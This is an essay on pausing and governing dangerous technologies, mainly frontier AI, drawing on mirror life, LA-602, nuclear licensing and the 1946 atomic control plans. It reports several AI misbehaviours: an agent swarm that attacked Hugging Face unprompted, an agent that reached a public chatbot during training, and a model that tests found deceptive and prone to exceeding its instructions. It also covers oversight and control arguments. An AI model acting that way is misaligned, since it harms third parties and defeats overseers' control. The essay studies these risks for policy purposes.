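The mirror-life warning of December 2024 came earlier in a technology's development than any of these. Thirty-eight scientists argued that nobody should create mirror-image bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They thought the technology was at least a decade away. Kate Adamala, one of the group, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed the question in 2025, and a UNESCO advisory committee recommended a global moratorium. It is still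 unsettled which research to stop, because chemists want to make mirror-image proteins for medicine, and some of the same tools could bring a mirror cell closer. Stopping work on mirror bacteria means giving up little for now, because nobody has built an industry around them and chemists can get most of the medical benefits without them.

### Technologies that people declined to pursue

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, has catalogued technologies that people had reason to pursue but did not, or pursued much less than they could have. Its examples, which include human cloning and schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, are evidence against the claim, often made by sceptics about pauses, that someone will always build a technology once it becomes possible. In a 2022 essay on slowing AI, Grace adds nuclear power, genetically modified food and vaccines against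 group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. American regulations effectively blocked those vaccines from 1979 to 2005, after several children in an early trial developed rheumatic fever.

The catalogue shows that restraint is possible without a world government, and often without any agreement between countries. The streptococcus case also shows that a halt can be a harmful mistake and still last for decades, because few people notice the benefits they are missing.

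The main objection is that few of these technologies offered a large strategic gain. A country could forgo human cloning without falling behind its rivals militarily. Nuclear weapons did offer such a gain, and some states still gave them up. Sweden abandoned its postwar nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, but it could expect some protection from the United States. None of the great powers that built nuclear weapons has given them up.

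If governments come to expect that they would lose control of a superintelligence, the objection becomes much weaker and the history of cloning becomes more relevant. Restraint on AI therefore depends partly on evidence about whether governments could keep control, which a pause could help to produce.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's dropped pledge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched his own AI company within months. The proposed limit was also hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

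Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't apply to work that could be done without advanced models. Governments could have used a six-month pause to write rules for reporting accidents or to train inspectors.

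Anthropic at first took a different approach. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it promised to pause training of any of its own models that reached certain danger thresholds unless it could be sure of safety. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". An architect of the change points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026.

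Anthropic was probably right that pausing on its own would not have stopped its rivals. But the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a pledge to pause also requires a company to stay able to pause, for example by arranging its finances and contracts so that a halt would not ruin it. Thezvi worries that without the pledge, Anthropic will not even prepare for a pause.

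A company can also promise to slow down if its competitors do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on Anthropic, dismisses an earlier pledge of this kind because some rival would always refuse, so the company would never have to keep it. This criticism is fair if the condition covers every developer in the world. A company would find it much harder to escape its promise if it named three or four competitors and specified what evidence would show that they had complied.

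### Slowing down in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which he defined as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He called for this because AI was speeding up AI research and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan doesn't require anyone to halt training and has three steps: giving evaluators the same access as employees, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and holding talks with authoritarian governments.

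Altman and Musk both endorsed the idea, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities, like guarding the weights, protects more against misuse than against a loss of control inside the company, and it would not stop a model from helping to build its successor.

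OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI set the terms of the pause itself. In October, Altman told staff that the company could not give up its competitive edge while waiting for others to coordinate, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), which cites The Information.

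Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January as a precaution. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), no security incident prompted the delay, and the company wanted time to protect its weights and improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

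Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei said could make a large difference. The effective delay may be even shorter, because smaller research projects continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei accepts these projects will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Developers can also make up lost time after any AI pause if they keep buying chips and improving their methods during it, because they can then train a larger model as soon as the pause ends.

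Outsiders also cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. There is some independent reason to believe the company, because its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, had mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic kept releasing products during the delay, including two new models on 9 November.

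Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research may continue, so the company has to decide which research qualifies. Amodei's proposed legal wait would last 60 to 90 days, and the responsible agency could extend it. If a developer produced a new frontier model every four months and stopped all capability research during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12% and 90 days would lengthen it by 75%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model.

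OpenAI has proposed thresholds instead of a fixed wait. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each one, much like the safety cases used in other industries. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model that on average assigns a one-in-ten probability to the correct next fragment of text has a perplexity of about 10, and a lower score means better prediction. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore build a much more capable system without crossing such a threshold.

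Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident or how he would discover that he was wrong, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant developer, which would remove the worry about authoritarian states. Campaigners have gone further and drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

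People disagree mainly about what a pause can achieve. If the risk of catastrophe comes mostly from carelessness, a few months of careful work before each new model could remove much of it, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, developers need to stop until somebody works out how.

In a roadmap in October, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a proposal for how governments could target the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. It is concerned that automated AI research could move too fast for safety work and government to keep up. Anthropic also considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including AI itself. Legislators might therefore receive the proposal at about the time they needed a law in force.

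### Judging a proposed pause

Anyone asked to support a pause can put four questions to the people who propose it.

1. What exactly stops? Researchers should be able to tell in advance whether their work is covered. Biologists in 1974 knew whether they were handling DNA from an animal virus, while AI developers in 2023 could only guess whether a new model would be "more powerful than GPT-4". The definition should also cover substitutes. A company that postpones pretraining can still improve an existing model with further training, or give it more compute for each answer. A limit on AI probably has to count compute across all stages, and restrict the use of new models in AI research.

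2. Who can defect, and how soon would others know? He Jiankui needed only a small team, and the world learned of his work after the twins were born. The list of possible defectors is much shorter for frontier models, which need so many chips, though each defector would have far more to gain. A pause that binds only American companies also needs an answer about China, even if the answer is that the American lead allows a delay of some months.

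3. What ends it, and who decides? With only a date, developers can simply wait. With only a condition, a halt may last for decades after the reason for it has gone, as the streptococcus rule did. A sound proposal combines a review date with a test that a model or a company could fail, and gives the decision to someone who does not profit from restarting. It also says what happens if the date arrives and nobody has met the test.

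4. What will people do in the meantime? The American funding pause of 2014 had a study to commission and a review procedure to write. An AI pause needs a similar list, with staff, money and compute assigned to each task. Researchers might test whether they can detect deception in current models, for instance, while engineers secure the weights and governments prepare to inspect data centres. The proposers should be able to name something that they expect to know at the end and do not know now, and say how a disappointing answer would change their plans.

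## Showing that a dangerous step is safe before taking it

Before a pause ends, someone has to decide whether the next step is safe enough. Manhattan Project physicists faced an extreme version of that decision, because some had wondered whether a single atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting of theorists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If a bomb made the air around it hot enough for this, the energy might heat the next layer of air, and the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found that Teller had made unjustified assumptions. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later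 set out the full answer in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test.

They compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose.

1. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse into magnesium and helium, they release about 17.7 million electronvolts. Nobody had measured how often colliding nuclei do this, so the authors assumed an extravagantly high rate.
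2. Hot air also loses energy, mainly because fast electrons give off X-rays as they pass close to nuclei, and the X-rays escape.
3. The gain and the loss both grow with the square of the air's density, so their ratio depends only on temperature.
4. The loss was larger at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

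An exploding fission bomb is about a thousandth as hot as that. Any fire would die out, like a chain reaction in which *k* is below 1.

The argument is strong because it relies on well-tested laws and on pessimistic assumptions where measurements were missing. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still called for more research because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundation". In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge used a new particle accelerator to measure how nitrogen nuclei react. But everyone who checked the question before the 1945 test worked on the bomb, and secrecy kept independent physicists from looking for mistakes.

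No known calculation produces the three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world that the project is often said to have accepted. LA-602 contains a ratio of energies but no probability. The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, in 1959. By her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the story and said that ignition was impossible. The limit would also have been surprisingly lax. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations.

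### The calculation that went wrong

Nine years after the first nuclear test, designers at the same laboratory made a serious error in a different calculation about fusion. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb released about 15.

The bomb in the March 1954 Castle Bravo test used fuel containing two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 splits when it absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this and treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, as nearly inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 too, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause more reactions. The additional fusion then split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese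 fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

The mistake was in the list of reactions, so checking the arithmetic again would not have caught it. LA-602 was less exposed to this kind of mistake because it assumed an extreme reaction rate instead of a likely one. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord points out that the weapons scientists made two major calculations about fusion and got one right. He considers that record far too poor to stake humanity's future on, though he does not conclude that the risk of ignition was 50%.

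### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg expressed this worry as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). In it, *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means the safety argument is sound.

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the risk that the safety experts calculate, and people often quote it as if it were the whole risk. The rest of the formula adds the danger that remains if the experts' argument is wrong. In that case, decision-makers have to fall back on what they would have believed without the argument, rather than treat the catastrophe as certain.

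Suppose experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated risk.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
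| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | About 1 in 20 |

Looking for flaws in the argument helps a great deal here, but refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion does not help at all. Ord and his co-authors distinguish flaws in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. The Bravo designers used a faulty model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a faulty calculation, in which one team's software produced figures in imperial units and another's treated them as metric.

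A second argument helps most when it would not fail for the same reason as the first. Physicists used this approach when people feared that particle colliders might create black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. Theory predicted no danger, but the reviewers of the Large Hadron Collider, who published their main report in 2008, also pointed out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth with higher energies for billions of years. This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while a slower one from a collider might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop the fast black holes, and they still exist. Nobody can make a similar argument about superintelligence, because nothing comparable has occurred in nature.

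### Licensing nuclear power stations

Nuclear regulation made this kind of argument routine and put the burden of proof on the company that wants to run the reactor. In the United States, a company traditionally needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. It submits an analysis of possible accidents and how the plant would withstand them. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) question the analysis, an independent committee reviews it, and members of the public can request a hearing. The company cannot start the reactor just because nobody has shown that the design is dangerous. Once the plant is running, inspectors work there permanently, and the NRC can order it to shut down.

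The NRC also has a benchmark for what counts as safe enough, which is less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate the rate by tracing each possible fault through the plant's defences. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the main and backup cooling systems each fail one time in 100, the chance of losing all cooling this way is one in 10 million per year. That figure is right only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

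A US government study in 1975 estimated the chance of a nuclear reactor's core melting at about one in 20,000 per year of operation. Four years later, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling. By then, American commercial reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years in total. An accident that early is a reason to suspect that the analysts had underestimated human error, though one accident cannot prove the estimate wrong.

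British regulators call the operator's argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Writing one does not guarantee safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and had treated the task as a paperwork exercise.

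### Why nuclear operators could police one another

Nine months after Three Mile Island, the American nuclear operators founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that peer pressure among the operators worked mainly because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

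Several other conditions helped. Most utilities were local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. INPO's teams included experienced staff from other plants, who were hard to fool. INPO graded each plant and showed the grades to the assembled chief executives, which embarrassed the worst performers in front of peers whose opinion they valued. Insurers also considered the grades. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, although stricter government rules probably contributed.

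Peer pressure had limits even under these conditions. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board for changes, and senior executives left.

AI companies share the fear that one company's accident will bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers and guard their methods, and a rival's disgrace could win them business. No regulator can yet order an AI company to halt operations over poor safety practices, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1987.

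### What a safety case for AI would have to show

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. For a very capable model, the developer would have to show that neither training it nor using it inside the company could lead to catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds.

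- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but outside safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could get past the safeguards but will not try.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

Inability is the easiest argument to test, but a developer can't use it for a superintelligence. Control becomes harder to show as a system gets better at finding weaknesses its guards have missed. The developer would then have to show that the system is trustworthy, or that another AI is trustworthy enough to vouch for it.

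The physicists of 1945 could put an upper limit on what burning air would do because they had a theory of how nuclei and radiation behave. No accepted theory predicts from a model's training what goals it will have or how it will act in untested situations. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Tests are still good at revealing problems. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. If the tests had found nothing, that would have been much weaker evidence that the model was safe than the actual results were that it was unsafe.

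Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and two colleagues at MIT tried to quantify the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games, and rated the players as chess federations do. They then considered a chain of supervisors overseeing a system 400 points stronger, a gap at which the better chess player would score about 91%. They calculated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game, but only 9–14% in the other three. Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends in a loss of control over the Earth. He estimates it at above 90%.

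Asking companies for this number would at least force them to state their assumptions. But the games are crude substitutes for real supervision, and two companies could calculate 1% and 90% without either making an arithmetic mistake. This uncertainty matters less if developers have to prove that their systems are safe, because a regulator could then refuse permission without believing Tegmark's figure. If a developer's argument had a 10% chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a 50% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 5%, even if the developer had calculated a much smaller one.

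### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

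The documents would cover how the company trains a model to behave, confines it and monitors it. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If nobody responds to a priority alarm within a set time, the run stops automatically. A colleague from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

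The written dissent is the most useful of these measures because it addresses the chance that the argument is flawed, but it depends on employees feeling free to write it. 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, reports that some OpenAI staff doubt the company's commitment to safety after it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called improper sharing of information with outside organisations.

Thezvi considers the guidelines a good list but not a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about relying on a list of known dangers. The Bravo designers similarly relied on a list of known reactions. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when safeguards stop it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also do not cover use of the finished model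 inside or outside the company. A model could therefore be trained safely and then help to build its successor without a further safety case.

### Limits on capability

The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed would determine when developers have to prove safety. Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested on 22 November that developers agree not to cross common limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which is the current practice. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender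 humanity's control over its future, and that they asked other developers to promise the same.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a cross-entropy loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the score that OpenAI wants to use, so with natural logarithms the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks that new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He can extrapolate the score but cannot predict what those abilities would be, whereas LA-602 could predict what would happen to air at temperatures nobody had ever produced.

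The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he has not proposed a first limit or a starting date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Outsiders cannot reproduce the published scores, because OpenAI measured them on its private code. Amodei's proposal is stronger on enforcement because he wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release.

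OpenAI does not oppose legislation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. But a capability threshold only determines when a developer must make a safety case, and someone still has to judge whether the case is sound. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

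### Who would check the argument

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to create a body that could do some of the judging. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would support independent evaluators working inside AI companies and set rules for reporting incidents. But 龙 reports that the companies disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

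The idea builds on a plan that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back, with a board made up mostly of independent experts. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. Hassabis did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A review before release also comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

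FINRA has powers that a voluntary authority would lack. Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls, which would reduce the risk of political interference. But INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that an industry body needs the backing of a government that can threaten to shut down its members' operations.

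The White House accord of 29 September also relies on audits. Its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, so a company could carry on even after a damning audit report.

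OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the accord through agreements signed on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether stress tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened inside the company, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These questions could form the core of a safety case.

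Apollo's terms are better than the accord requires. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. None of the four assessors can stop a training run. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

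### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia object that rules of this kind would burden new developers and amount to regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. The proposals they object to include a draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also require AI laboratories to undergo at least two independent assessments a year.

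The economics behind the objection are sound. A safety case that cost $20 million would add 4% to the cost of a $500 million model, but it could bankrupt a start-up. The largest companies could also write standards that suit their own methods. Meta and Nvidia also have commercial interests, since Meta competes with the authority's founders and Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer.

Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to the most capable models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed exempting projects below a capability threshold from licences and audits, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Companies with enough money to train a frontier model can usually pay for the checks too.

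This answers most of the complaint about cost, provided the exemption depends on what a model can do. Exempting every start-up would be a mistake, because a small company that used distillation or a cheaper training method could also build a dangerous model. The reply does not address who writes the standards. Hassabis's independent majority on the board would help if the companies did not choose those members. Publishing the tests' pass marks would let outsiders see whether the founders had set them to suit their own models.

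## Designing international control that rivals will accept

No American standards body has authority over a laboratory in China, so holding rivals to the same limits requires an agreement between governments. Diplomats made the most serious attempt to reach such an agreement over a new technology from 1944 to 1949, when they tried to place atomic energy under an international authority, an idea they called international control. They failed, but their rival plans show in detail what each side feared.

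### Three plans for atomic energy

Niels Bohr wanted talks to start before anyone had a bomb. In a memorandum of July 1944, part of which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" to human security. He asked Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating, but gave no details about inspection or the order of steps. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. In September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in a secret note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

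American officials became more interested in international control after Hiroshima. In March 1946 a board of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer completed the most detailed American plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The consultants thought it unrealistic to rely on a ban on atomic weapons, even one backed by inspectors. An inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to work out what its owners intended. If only an international authority could lawfully run such plants, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its owners intended.

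The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. Countries could keep less dangerous reactors under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a large advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants in their territory.

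*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left much of the timetable to later negotiation. The consultants thought the order of steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They also reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so a breakdown would leave the country "in a favorable position", but Soviet readers could see that advantage too.

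President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, Baruch's one major change was to add penalties. The consultants had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for swift and certain punishment, and said that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

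Zaidi and Dafoe identify further changes by Baruch, who left more of the mining and refining to private companies and wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, before the United States had revealed anything comparable. The early survey was not entirely his doing, because the consultants had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite sequence. His draft convention, from an official Soviet collection hosted by Marxists Internet Archive, required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months after it took effect.

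| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority, with more left to private companies | National governments |
| First major step | Control of uranium and thorium | Survey of uranium and thorium | Ban on atomic weapons |
| When American bombs go | During a transition still to be negotiated | After controls are working | Within three months |
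| Response to cheating | Not specified | Penalties that no country can veto | Each country punishes its own violators |

The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that bans alone had a poor record. Papers Past's *SOVIET’S PROPOSAL*, a newspaper report from that July, reports his example, the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare. Major states had signed it and later held large stocks. In June 1947 the Soviet Union added an inspectorate to its proposal. The inspectors could visit any atomic plant and make special visits if they suspected cheating, but they could only recommend action to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1948 Soviet diplomats offered to start the ban and the controls at the same time.

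In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. In November 1949, two months after the world learned of the first Soviet test, a speaker in the General Assembly was still complaining that the Soviet plan lacked effective enforcement, according to a United Nations record.

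Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which probably mattered least. Critics including Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. But Baruch had told the American public that his position on the veto was essential, so he had little room to trade it for something more useful.

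### Why neither side would go first

A simple example shows why the order of steps caused so much trouble. Suppose one state has bombs, and the other has a secret programme whose mines and factories foreigners cannot locate. Each scores 5 if both give up their asset, and 0 if the talks fail. If one gives up its asset and the other then keeps its own, the first scores −10 and the second 8.

The state that moves second does better by walking away, which gives it 8 rather than 5. The first mover can see this, so it refuses to start, whichever state it is. Baruch's plan exposed the Soviet Union first and Gromyko's exposed the United States first, so each was unacceptable to the other side.

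A state might still go first if it thought its rival was more likely to complete the deal than these numbers imply. If *p* is the chance that the rival will complete it, the first mover expects 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is above 0 only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Dividing the exchange into ten equal steps reduces the danger. At each step the first mover risks only 1, and the rival would gain only 0.8 by quitting, much less than the 5 it would get by finishing. Going first is then worthwhile if *p* is more than one-sixth.

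Stages work this well only if both sides can give up what they have a little at a time. The Soviet Union could not do that with its secrecy, because once American bomber crews knew where its plants were, it could not make them forget. Wallace told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Bombs are easier to give up in stages, but the last few matter more than the first, because a state that secretly kept ten would be the only one armed.

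Some parts of an AI agreement would be easier to divide into steps. For example, two governments could shut down data centres in matching stages and restart them if the agreement failed. Disclosing training methods is more like disclosing the location of a uranium mine, because a rival cannot unlearn what it has been told. A promise to delete model weights is hard to trust when anyone can keep a copy.

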